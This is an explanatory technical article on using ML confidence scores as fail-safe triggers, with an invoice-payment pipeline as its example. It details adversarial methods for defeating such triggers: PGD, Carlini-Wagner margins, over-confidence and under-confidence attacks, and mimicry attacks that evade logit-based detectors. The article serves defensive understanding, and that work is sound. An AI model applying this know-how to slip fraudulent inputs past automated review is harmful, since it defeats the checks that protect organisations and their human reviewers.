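# Confidence scores as fail-safe triggers under adversarial input

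## What a confidence trigger is and how it is meant to work

A confidence trigger is a rule that stops an automated process, or hands a case to someone else, when a machine-learning model gives its output a low confidence score. Designers use these rules in systems that run in stages, where a mistake by an early model (the upstream component) carries through to the later stages. Image classifiers, text readers, object detectors and small language models can all supply the score. The idea is much older than deep learning, since C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a character-recognition system should decline to answer. Researchers now study it as "selective prediction" and "classification with a reject option".

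A company might pay its suppliers automatically. A scanner produces an image of an invoice. A text recogniser, a model that turns pictures of writing into characters, reads the image and gives each piece of text a confidence score between 0 and 1. A language model then extracts the amount due from the text. The company's software pays that amount unless the recogniser's confidence falls below 0.9, in which case it sends the invoice to a clerk.

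Commercial services recommend nearly this arrangement. Microsoft's guidance for Azure AI Content Understanding, a document-reading service, gives the example of an invoice whose total has a confidence score under 0.80, and advises routing that document to manual review. It suggests a lower threshold for a comments field and a higher one for the date on which a contract ends. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a review service on the same principle, and AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives low-quality scans and poor handwriting as typical reasons for needing it. (AWS closed that service to new customers in July 2026, though existing customers keep it.)

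### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a score, a threshold, an escalation and a fallback, and each part rests on an assumption of its own.

The score is a number the model produces with each output. It is useful only if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones. The threshold is the cut-off, 0.9 in the invoice system, and whoever sets it assumes that next month's invoices will resemble the ones used to choose it. Escalation means handing the case to a person, a stronger model or a safe default action. This assumes that the clerk has time to look and does better than the machine on the cases that arrive. The fallback is what the system does in the meantime, or if nobody is available. The invoice system holds the payment. Holding a payment for a day does little harm, but stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous, so the assumption that inaction is safe needs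 checking case by case. Microsoft's transparency note for Content Understanding warns customers against uses where no human reviewer or secondary method is available.

The invoice system also has a weakness that involves no attacker. A trigger covers only the stages whose errors can change its score, and this one uses the recogniser's score. If the language model wrongly picks the subtotal from a legible page, that score will still be high because the text was read correctly. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, written for a related document service, tells customers to check the text-reading and field-extraction scores separately because the first does not affect the second, though newer custom models on that service do factor word confidence into field confidence.

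### Where the score comes from

A classifier typically ends with one raw number per class, its logit. For a text recogniser the classes are the possible characters. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest p_k becomes the output, and the usual confidence score is that largest value.

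Suppose the recogniser must decide whether a mark is a 1, a 7 or a 4. On a clean scan the logits are 8, 2 and 1, and softmax gives the 1 a score of 0.997. On a blurred scan of the same mark the logits are 3, 2.2 and 1. The output is still 1, but the score drops to 0.63, which is below a threshold of 0.9 and so triggers the fail-safe.

Some triggers use entropy instead, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes:

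H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every class has an equal share. It is about 0.02 for the clean mark and 0.86 for the blurred one, out of a maximum of 1.10. High entropy means low confidence, so the inequality is reversed. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) accept an image only if its entropy is at or below the threshold.

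Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all three leaves the score unchanged. The formula also does not compare the mark on the page with the marks the recogniser was trained on. A score of 0.997 in this example means that one logit is about six higher than the next highest, and an attacker who can search over many small changes to the image can often produce that gap.

Documentation usually describes confidence as the probability that an answer is right. Microsoft, for example, explains a score of 0.95 as meaning correct 19 times out of 20. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed share of its answers that are correct. Engineers often correct a badly calibrated model after training by dividing all its logits by a constant, called the temperature, which they fit on labelled data.

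A trigger needs scores that rank outputs correctly, with the mistakes at the bottom, and calibration does not guarantee this. A recogniser that gives every invoice a score of 0.92 and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger, because no threshold separates its correct readings from its wrong ones. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that recalibration that only stretches or compresses the scale does not fix ranking errors. Providers do measure ranking. Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) reports improvements of up to 14 percent in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Like calibration, that figure describes the documents in the test set.

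### Choosing the threshold on ordinary data

Two quantities describe how a trigger performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct outputs tend to score higher than incorrect ones, also lowers selective risk.

Suppose the company runs a pilot on 1,000 invoices, has clerks check every one, and finds that the system misread 83 of them. It can then work out how each threshold would have performed. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last column counts one unit for each review and ten for each wrong payment, assuming clerks make no mistakes.

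| Threshold | Sent to a clerk | Coverage | Wrong payments | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.00 | 83 | 8.3% | 830 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.96 | 55 | 5.7% | 590 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 0.88 | 27 | 3.1% | 390 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 15 | 1.9% | 350 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.70 | 7 | 1.0% | 370 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the clerks review a fifth of the invoices and catch 68 of the 83 errors. About a third of the invoices they review are wrong, compared with fewer than one in fifty of those that go straight to payment. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would stop eight more wrong payments but require a hundred more reviews, which is not worth it at these costs.

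Chow's rule gives the same answer without the table. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, accepting an output that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p. The company should therefore accept when 1 − p is at most c, which means when p is at least 1 − c. If a wrong payment costs as much as ten reviews, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. Unlike the table, which counts errors directly, the rule needs calibrated scores because it treats the score as p.

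This is why Microsoft's transparency note recommends a pilot before anyone sets a threshold, and offers 0.80 only as an example. Google's document service sets a default threshold automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Evaluate performance*, the default is the value that maximises the F1 score on a labelled test set. F1 gives equal weight to precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of true values that the system finds). This default is sensible for extraction quality, but it ignores the cost of a wrong payment, so a company that wants a fail-safe trigger should choose its own threshold.

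On ordinary data the method can work very well. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that is wrong on about 5% of its test images. If a threshold accepts only the 80% of images the classifier is most confident about, the error rate among those images is about 0.5%.

A confidence trigger relies on errors and low scores having a common cause. Blur, for example, removes the detail that separates a 1 from a 7, so the logits move closer together. This loss of detail lowers the confidence score and makes a misreading more likely. A coffee stain or a bad photocopy often has the same effect. The trigger works as long as low scores and errors occur together.

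### The assumption about future inputs

The table describes only the pilot invoices. To use it for later invoices, the company has to assume that their scores will relate to errors in a similar way.

That assumption can fail without any malice, for example when a new supplier uses an odd typeface or the office buys a different scanner. Rabanser notes that under such shifts a trigger may abstain far too often or accept inputs it should have rejected. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on ambiguous cases in selective prediction, points out that a single confidence score also does not identify whether the trouble is ordinary error, unfamiliar data or evidence missing from the input.

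Benign changes of this kind aren't aimed at moving the score in a particular direction, but an attacker's changes are. The 1.9% in the table is an average over invoices that nobody designed to be misread, so it doesn't describe the invoices a fraudster would submit. If one crafted invoice joins the 800 accepted ones, the company's measured selective risk rises from 1.9% to 2.0%, which no one monitoring the average would notice. The selective risk for crafted invoices alone might be close to 100%.

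Sournac and colleagues measured how much attacks worsen the trade-off between coverage and risk. Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they tested classifiers trained to resist attack and measured the share of images a trigger could accept while keeping errors to 5%. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, that share was 26%, 23% and 18% for three established training methods. If anything, these shares overstate how well a trigger would perform in practice, because they come from curves drawn on the attacked images themselves, whereas a designer has to fix the threshold beforehand. Attacks harmed the accept-or-reject decision more than common corruptions such as blur and noise did.

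### The attacker

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Two of the goals matter for triggers. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output that the attacker wants. For example, a supplier might send an invoice that people read as 1,400 but the recogniser reads as 9,400. An auditor who later checked the scan would see an invoice for 1,400 and blame the software. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system.

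An attacker's access to the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the resulting labels, sometimes with confidence scores. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the learned parameters. The supplier in the example may see only whether the money arrives. He can still practise on his own recogniser and hope the attack also works on the company's. If the company uses a freely downloadable recogniser, he may have the same model.

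Researchers usually also limit the size of the change, so that the altered input still looks like the original. A common limit requires that no pixel value move by more than a fixed amount ε:

max over i of |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε

where x is the original image and x' the altered one. Sournac and colleagues set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale and hard to see. They also ran tests with a limit on the overall length of the change, which lets a few pixels move a lot.

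Such limits make experiments comparable, but they do not bind a forger, who composes the whole document and only needs to get it past anyone who might look at it. Invisible text may be enough, since Microsoft acknowledges in its transparency note that Content Understanding will return content "not visible to the human eye". The service may then have read the page correctly, in which case a high score would not be a malfunction.

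The attacker's knowledge of the trigger matters as much as knowledge of the model. An attack that looks only for a wrong label can stop as soon as the label flips. The input is then close to the boundary between two classes, where the top two logits are nearly equal and the score is low, so the trigger may well catch it. Galil and El-Yaniv make this point about ordinary adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, searches for an x' within the size limit that makes the model give the output the attacker wants with a score of at least 0.9. Tests that use only label-flipping attacks therefore make a trigger look better than it is. The threshold is not much of a secret either, since Microsoft prints 0.80 in its public examples and some customers presumably leave it there.

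### Three ways to defeat a trigger

An over-confidence attack gives a wrong output a high score. For example, the recogniser misreads an amount as 9,400 with a confidence of 0.97. Because that score is above the 0.9 threshold, the payment goes through without raising an alarm or being checked by a clerk.

An attack can also exploit errors the model already makes. Galil and El-Yaniv built one that leaves every predicted label unchanged. It raises the model's confidence in wrong predictions by pushing those images further from the decision boundary, and lowers its confidence in correct ones by moving them towards it. They tested it on EfficientNetB0, an image classifier whose accuracy on a standard set of 50,000 photographs stayed at 77.67%. With white-box access and changes of at most 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, little more than one step in 256, nearly all of the model's most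 confident 20% of predictions were wrong. Selective risk, averaged over every possible threshold, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. A black-box version, built on ten stand-in models, raised it to 18.5% with changes of the same size. The attacker does have to know, or guess well, which predictions are wrong. This is difficult across a whole dataset, but a supplier already knows what his own invoice says.

An under-confidence attack causes a correct output to get a low score. One such invoice only wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, but many of them amount to an availability attack. Suppose the company's clerks can handle 250 reviews for every 1,000 invoices, and the trigger normally sends them 200. Someone who submits another 100 correct invoices, each altered to score below 0.9, raises the load to 300, and the queue begins to grow. The company can pay late, hire more clerks or lower the threshold.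 On the pilot figures, lowering it to 0.8 would raise wrong payments from 15 to 27 per thousand even if nobody attacked the amounts, and it would also make an over-confidence attack easier. Rabanser studies a related attack in which a model's operator trains it to give low confidence scores for chosen groups of people, so that the operator can refuse them service while appearing cautious. The invoice attack alters the input instead of the model, so anyone who can send an invoice can try it.

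Finally, there may be no output to score. If an alteration stops the recogniser from finding the line with the total, it returns neither text nor a confidence score for that line. A rule such as "send to a clerk any field that scores below 0.9" then has no score to check. Depending on how the programmer wrote the next step, the software may halt, or it may pay the next best number on the page. Some pipelines discard low-scoring outputs before anyone sees them, so a low score becomes a missing one. A blank can also have a high score. Microsoft tells customers to expect high confidence for an empty table cell if that cell was mostly empty in the training documents.

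A separate check for presence deals with part of this. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* lists a missing form field as a reason for human review, alongside scores in a chosen range and random sampling of forms regardless of confidence. The presence check works for invoices because every invoice should have a total, so a missing one is suspicious. A road camera has no such list of things that must appear. The next stage receives no detections whether the road is empty or the detector has missed a pedestrian.

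## How an attack sets a classifier's confidence

A white-box attacker can work out which pixels to brighten or darken to raise the score of any class, including a wrong one, and can keep going until that score is above the threshold.

### The targeted loss

Suppose the supplier wants the recogniser to read the leading 1 of 1,400 as a 9. He needs a single number for how far the recogniser is from doing so, which researchers call a loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target class t:

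L = −ln p_t

The loss is large when p_t is near 0 and approaches zero as p_t approaches 1. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss for the correct class. The attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights.

The attacker starts from the genuine scan and repeats a routine called projected gradient descent. He calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. He moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, ran 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε at 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

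Substituting the softmax formula shows what the routine does to the logits:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(z_t − z_k))), where the sum runs over every class k other than t

The loss depends only on the gaps between the target logit and the other logits, so an attack can lower it only by widening at least one of those gaps. When the label flips, the target logit roughly equals the next highest, so p_t is about 0.5 (if no third class is close). The loss is still about 0.69 at that point, and further steps keep widening the gap. An attacker who knows the threshold can stop once p_t reaches it (a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a loss of 0.105), or can simply run all 50 steps.

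### One mark under noise and under attack

The table follows one mark, a genuine 1, through noise and through an attack. The logits are invented, and the threshold is 0.9.

| Image | Logits for 1, 9 and 4 | Output | Score | Loss for target 9 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 6, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.02 | accepts |
| Noisy scan | 3.2, 2.4, 1.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.29 | flags |
| Attack, label just flipped | 4, 4.2, 1 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.62 | flags |
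| Attack, some steps later | 3, 7, 1 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.02 | accepts |
| Attack, finished | 2, 11, 1 | 9 | above 0.999 | 0.0002 | accepts |

The trigger sends a correct reading of the noisy scan to a clerk but lets the finished attack through. It would have caught the attack only during the few steps around the change in the predicted label.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. When two classes are in contention, the score is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between their logits. A score of 0.9 needs a gap of 2.2, 0.99 needs 4.6 and 0.999 needs 6.9, so each extra nine requires the attacker to widen the gap by about 2.3. The finished attack already has a gap of 9. In the pilot, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 also sent a hundred more honest invoices to the clerks for review.

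The attacker can choose the score, but only within limits. How far he can widen the gap depends on ε and on the model, and training against attacks can reduce it.

### Stopping at the boundary or demanding a margin

Some attacks don't produce a high score because the attacker or experimenter wasn't aiming for one. Researchers often look for the smallest change that flips a label, since a tiny change makes the most striking demonstration. DeepFool, a well-known method for doing this, searches for the nearest decision boundary. Its results resemble the third row of the table.

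Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack in 2017 that lets the user decide. In its most common form it searches for the image x' that minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c · max( max over k ≠ t of z_k − z_t, −κ )

The first term keeps the change to the input small. The second compares the target logit with the largest other logit, and the constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The attacker chooses κ, the margin by which the target logit should exceed the largest other logit. While the margin is below κ, widening it reduces the second term. Once the margin reaches κ, the second term stops falling, and the search can reduce the total further only by making the change smaller.

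With κ at 0, the search therefore settles just past the boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that any slight further change may stop such an example from fooling the classifier. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that zero is the default setting. Examples with higher confidence generally lie further from the boundary. Low scores reported for Carlini and Wagner's attack may therefore reflect only the default κ.

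Raising κ raises the score directly, a point that *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) makes about its own use of the attack. An attacker can even calculate the value he needs. If the target leads every rival by κ, its score is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−κ))

where K is the number of classes. With three classes, a lead of 2.9 guarantees a score of 0.9. With a thousand classes, a lead of about 9.1 does so even in the worst case, when all 999 rivals are tied. Hosseini and colleagues set κ to 50, which in practice means asking for as large a lead as the size limit allows.

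Working with logits also avoids vanishing gradients. When the score is close to 1, −ln p_t is almost flat. In the last row of the table, a small rise in the target logit lowers the loss by only 0.00017 times as much, and on a more extreme example the computer may round the gradient to zero. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Carlini and Wagner noticed this problem and replaced the loss for that reason. The difference between two logits has no such flat region. An attack that stalls against an over-confident model may therefore be failing only because its loss function is unsuitable.

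### Why random noise does not add up

The attack and the noise in the table might change each pixel by a similar amount. The difference lies in whether the changes work together. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, in which a logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. If w is the list of weights and η the list of changes to the inputs, the logit shifts by

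w · η = w_1 η_1 + … + w_n η_n

An attacker who can change each input by at most ε gets the largest shift by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, so the total is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

Suppose a greyscale image has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and each pixel changes by 0.03. Each change contributes only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but 10,000 such contributions in the same direction add up to 3.0. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03. The aligned changes therefore have a hundred times the effect of the random ones, although both alter every pixel by the same amount.

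The advantage grows with resolution. An image of 200 by 200 pixels with weights of the same size gives an aligned shift of 12 and a random shift of about 0.06. If the weights describe the gap between the 9 and the 1, a shift of 12 turns a deficit of 4, as in the clean scan, into a lead of 8. (Equal weights are the best case for the attacker in this comparison. If a few pixels carry most of the weight, the ratio falls below √n.)

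Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. It worked on networks that are not linear overall, one of which made its mistakes with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also tried random noise as a defence, but a network trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise. Random changes almost never point in the direction that an attacker would choose, so training on them gives little protection.

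Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version. For a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as large, in Euclidean length, as the smallest change that can flip the label. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary does not curve too sharply, and their experiments on deep networks agreed closely with it. For an attacker who can optimise only within m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker who controls 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest one, which may still be invisible in a large image. This puts a forger with partial control over a page much closer to an attacker with full control than to random noise from a dirty scanner.

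Although random changes tend to cancel, the classifier lost a lot of confidence on the noisy scan in the table because real degradation is usually much larger than 0.03 per pixel, and much of it isn't random in the way that makes changes cancel. Fading, for example, weakens the pattern that the weights respond to. In a linear model without constant terms, halving an image's contrast halves every logit, which would turn 6, 2 and 1 into 3, 1 and 0.5 and lower the score from 0.98 to 0.82. Changes push one wrong logit far above the rest only if they line up with that class's weights, and a coffee stain would do that only by chance.

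### Where the linear argument simplifies

Researchers still dispute how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from linearity. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning they act as one linear function in one region of the input space and as a different one in the next. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that an image and its attacked version are close enough for the same linear function to apply to both. To support this, they plotted the logits for one handwritten 4 along the direction of attack and found conspicuously straight segments.

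In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. They developed a method for finding every point along a line where a network switches from one linear function to another, and applied it to the line between an image and its attacked version. In networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this line crossed many linear regions, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction. They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of over 250%. They argue that these results falsify the assumption.

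There are also theoretical objections. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports that Tanay and Griffin found classes on which linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples, while later work by others supported a role for linearity. Li, Fan and colleagues ran a series of controlled experiments in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) and still listed linearity among the major causes, along with the geometry of the categories and the constraint that the class scores sum to one.

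The figures of 3.0 and 0.03 therefore illustrate why small changes can accumulate, but they are a poor guide to how far a particular network's logits will move. This limitation matters less to an attacker than to a theorist, because projected gradient descent recalculates the gradient after every small step and so needs the network to be roughly linear only over one step.

### High confidence far from the training data

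A network can also assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data, without any careful alignment of pixels. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, which are built from linear layers and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class for the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

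The proof rests on the regions described above. A ReLU network has finitely many of them, so a straight line that runs outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, one linear function describes the network, and the logits are

z(αx) = α V x + a

for a fixed matrix V and a fixed list of constants a. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α. If they grow as 0.5α, for instance, the gap is 5 when α is 10 and 50 when α is 100. The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region, since two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap for ever. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

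The paper describes small adversarial changes as a "related but different" problem. A small attack changes a real document, which has a right answer, by at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong one. The theorem covers inputs arbitrarily far from the data, which may have no right answer. It doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, though the paper adds that its technique can in principle still produce confident predictions on them. The theorem is a better fit for numerical inputs without a fixed range, or for a software fault that feeds pixel values from 0 to 255 into a network that expects 0 to 1, which multiplies every input by 255.

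Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option based on the classifier's output cannot help, so a confidence trigger will not catch these inputs. Temperature scaling fails because it only divides the gap between class scores by a constant, and the gap still grows without limit. The fault lies in the architecture, and radial basis function networks do not share it. They respond only near stored examples and assign nearly equal probability to every class far from their data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple network of this type made many mistakes under attack but gave them an average confidence of only 1.2%. It also generalised poorly, so it was not a practical replacement.

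The theorem does not apply to some modern networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can reach 1 in the limit only if the gap between one logit and the others grows without bound. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, prevents this by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the training data, does not keep them bounded. Bounded logits give a trigger only limited protection, because a gap of 2.2 is enough to pass a threshold of 0.9 and the bound may be far higher. A limit on confidence far from the data also does not restrict what an attacker can do close to a real image.

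### Flagging abnormally high logits

If attacks push logits up, a defender can try flagging any that are too high. The softmax score can't be used to find them because it saturates. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most models use, the score rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17, and a larger gap doesn't change it.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, showed that images with the same confidence score can have very different logits. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50, an image classifier, identified it as a radio with a confidence of 1, and then kept optimising. Three versions had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, all with the same score. The highest logit for any genuine photograph in a standard validation set was about 52, and for the radio class it was about 23. Their method did not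 restrict how visible the change was, so an attack with a tight limit on the size of the change might not produce logits this large.

The raw logits do expose these over-optimised examples. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, proposed a separate ceiling for each class:

T = Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the logits for correctly classified training images. If those values are 10 and 16 and k is 3, the rule flags any logit above 34. With k at 3, the rule wrongly flagged no more than 0.07% of genuine images on any model tested. Setting k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the model, eliminated false alarms. The check takes almost no computation.

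They reported that the ceiling covers 26% of the adversarial space for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for larger photographs. For each class, they took the range from zero to the highest logit an attack reached and measured the share above the ceiling, then averaged over classes. An attacker can choose where in that range to stop, so these figures are not detection rates.

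Ozbulak and colleagues concede that a white-box attacker can add a limit on the logits to his search. In the worked example, he can aim for logits of 2, 6 and 1, which are the clean scan's logits with the first two swapped. The 9 then gets a score of 0.98, the same as the genuine 1 received, and the highest logit is still 6. No rule about logit size will separate the two scans unless the ceiling for a 9 is unusually low.

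By raising several classes together, an attacker can evade rules that flag scores suspiciously close to 1 or abnormally wide gaps between logits. In the 2018 experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues raised two classes at once, and the score stayed near 0.6 while the logits climbed far beyond those of natural images. A score of 0.6 would set off an ordinary low-confidence trigger, but an attacker can aim higher. Logits of 2, 103 and 100 give a score of 0.95, which is above the threshold but not suspiciously close to 1. A ceiling on raw logits would catch that example, so a careful attacker would use 1, 6 and 3, which give nearly the same score. An under-confidence attack can use the same method, raising a rival class until it almost ties with the right one.

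The ceiling may work better against attackers who can't see the model. Ozbulak and colleagues made examples on one network and tested them on another. As they optimised the examples further, the share that fooled the second network kept rising long after the score on the first had stopped changing. The supplier who practises on his own recogniser therefore has a reason to over-optimise. The company's recogniser may then produce abnormal logits too, depending on how similar the two models are.

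More elaborate statistics do no better once the attacker knows about them. Attacks leave traces in the logits. For example, *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that projected gradient descent usually raised their average across 50,000 photographs. A detector presented at a conference in 2019 added random noise to each image and checked whether the logits moved back towards a different class. It caught 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones. Hosseini and colleagues designed a mimicry attack against it. They recorded the average logits of genuine images in each class, with and without noise, and searched for altered images whose logits matched the averages for the target class.

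Detection fell to 2.2% or less, even with the detector set to allow false alarms on 5% of genuine images, so it was more likely to flag a genuine image than an attacked one. Training a new detector on the mimicry examples raised detection to 62.7%, but this dropped to 1.7% when the researchers attacked the classifier and the new detector together. A detector trained over many rounds of attack and response reached 2.9%. These tests used one network and one dataset, and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

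## Measured confidence on clean, noisy and attacked images

In the worked example, the noisy scan scored 0.61 and the finished attack scored above 0.999. Real classifiers sometimes show the same pattern and sometimes the reverse.

The best recent evidence that attacks can raise confidence comes from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by choosing the closest match among short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog". In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, ranging from pets and cars to satellite images. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, and changed no pixel by more than 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64% to about 4% or less. Even though CLIP now almost always got the images wrong, its entropy fell on most of the datasets under all three attacks,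 which means its confidence rose. The size of the change varied with the dataset and the attack.

These attacks were designed only to cause wrong answers, and the drop in entropy was a side effect. On the affected datasets, a trigger based on entropy would tend to accept the attacked images more readily than the originals.

The study compared attacked images with clean ones and included no noisy images. If noise lowers CLIP's confidence, then attacked images must also score higher than noisy ones on those datasets. That is a plausible inference, but the study did not measure it.

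### The remedy for CLIP and its cost

The usual way to harden CLIP is to train its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers, until attacked images match the correct description again. Lu and colleagues argue that this ignores how well an image should match all the other descriptions. A wolf, for instance, should still look somewhat like a dog. Their method, called UCAT, tries to preserve the whole pattern of matches and its overall strength. It first converts each match into an amount of evidence:

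α_k = exp((s_k + 1) / 0.07)

Here s_k is the similarity between the image and description k, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing α_k by the sum of all the α values gives the probability of class k. The sum measures the total evidence, which softmax discards. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with two descriptions, and another has 0.20 and 0.10. Both get a top probability of 0.81, but the first has about four times as much total evidence.

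The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of class probabilities is. Fine-tuning then minimises

L = L_match + λ · KL( Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_clean) )

The first term falls as the attacked image matches the correct description better. The second measures how far the attacked image's distribution has moved from the clean image's, and λ sets its weight. Swapping the order of the two distributions cut average accuracy on clean images from 54% to 37%, and matching ordinary softmax probabilities instead gave 45%.

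After this training, uncertainty on CIFAR-10 again rose with the difficulty of the input. Across the 16 datasets, the ordering of clean and attacked images became more consistent, although Lu and colleagues describe the problem as mitigated, not solved. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, but about seven in ten attacked images were still mislabeled, so a trigger would still have many errors to catch.

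Training against attacks lowered accuracy on clean images from 64.5% to 54.2% on average, and to 45.2% when the attacks were twice as large. The drop was smaller with training on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where accuracy fell from 64.9% to 60.5% across 15 datasets.

UCAT also did badly on two specialised collections, EuroSAT (satellite images) and PCAM (tissue samples). On EuroSAT, clean accuracy dropped from 43% to 19%, and accuracy under PGD was 3%, compared with about 12% for several rival methods. Lu and colleagues explain that CLIP was weak on such images to begin with, so the training had little to preserve. The averages are therefore not a reliable guide for images that look unlike ordinary photographs.

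### Studies that put noise and attacks side by side

Few studies compare noisy and attacked images directly, and the best-known early comparison contradicts the claim. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested four Bayesian neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions of many networks sampled from those ranges. The paper compared clean digits, digits with random Gaussian noise, and digits attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which did not target the networks' uncertainty estimates.

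Rawat and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with the strength of both the noise and the attack, whether measured by entropy or by disagreement among the sampled networks. They concluded that the networks responded very similarly to noise and attacks.

However, the images in their closest side-by-side comparison were heavily altered. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attack had a size of 0.5. An attack of that size is about 127 times the limit in the CLIP study and would be obvious to anyone looking at the digit. The researchers also computed those attacks on a separate, ordinary network, so the Bayesian networks faced a black-box attack. Smaller white-box attacks raised uncertainty too, and one of the four networks became less certain even when the change was too small to see. The size of the changes therefore doesn't fully explain the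 result, but the result doesn't cover attacks that take many steps.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) made noisy images with changes as large as those in their attacked images. They trained a detector on two signals: the uncertainty of a network that randomly switches off some of its units, and the distance of an image's internal features from those of the training data. The detector separated attacked images from a pool of clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 85% to 93%, against standard attacks that were not designed to evade it. Attacked images evidently differed from equally altered noisy ones, but because the result combines two signals, it does not show whether the classifier's own confidence score was higher on the attacked images or on the noisy ones.

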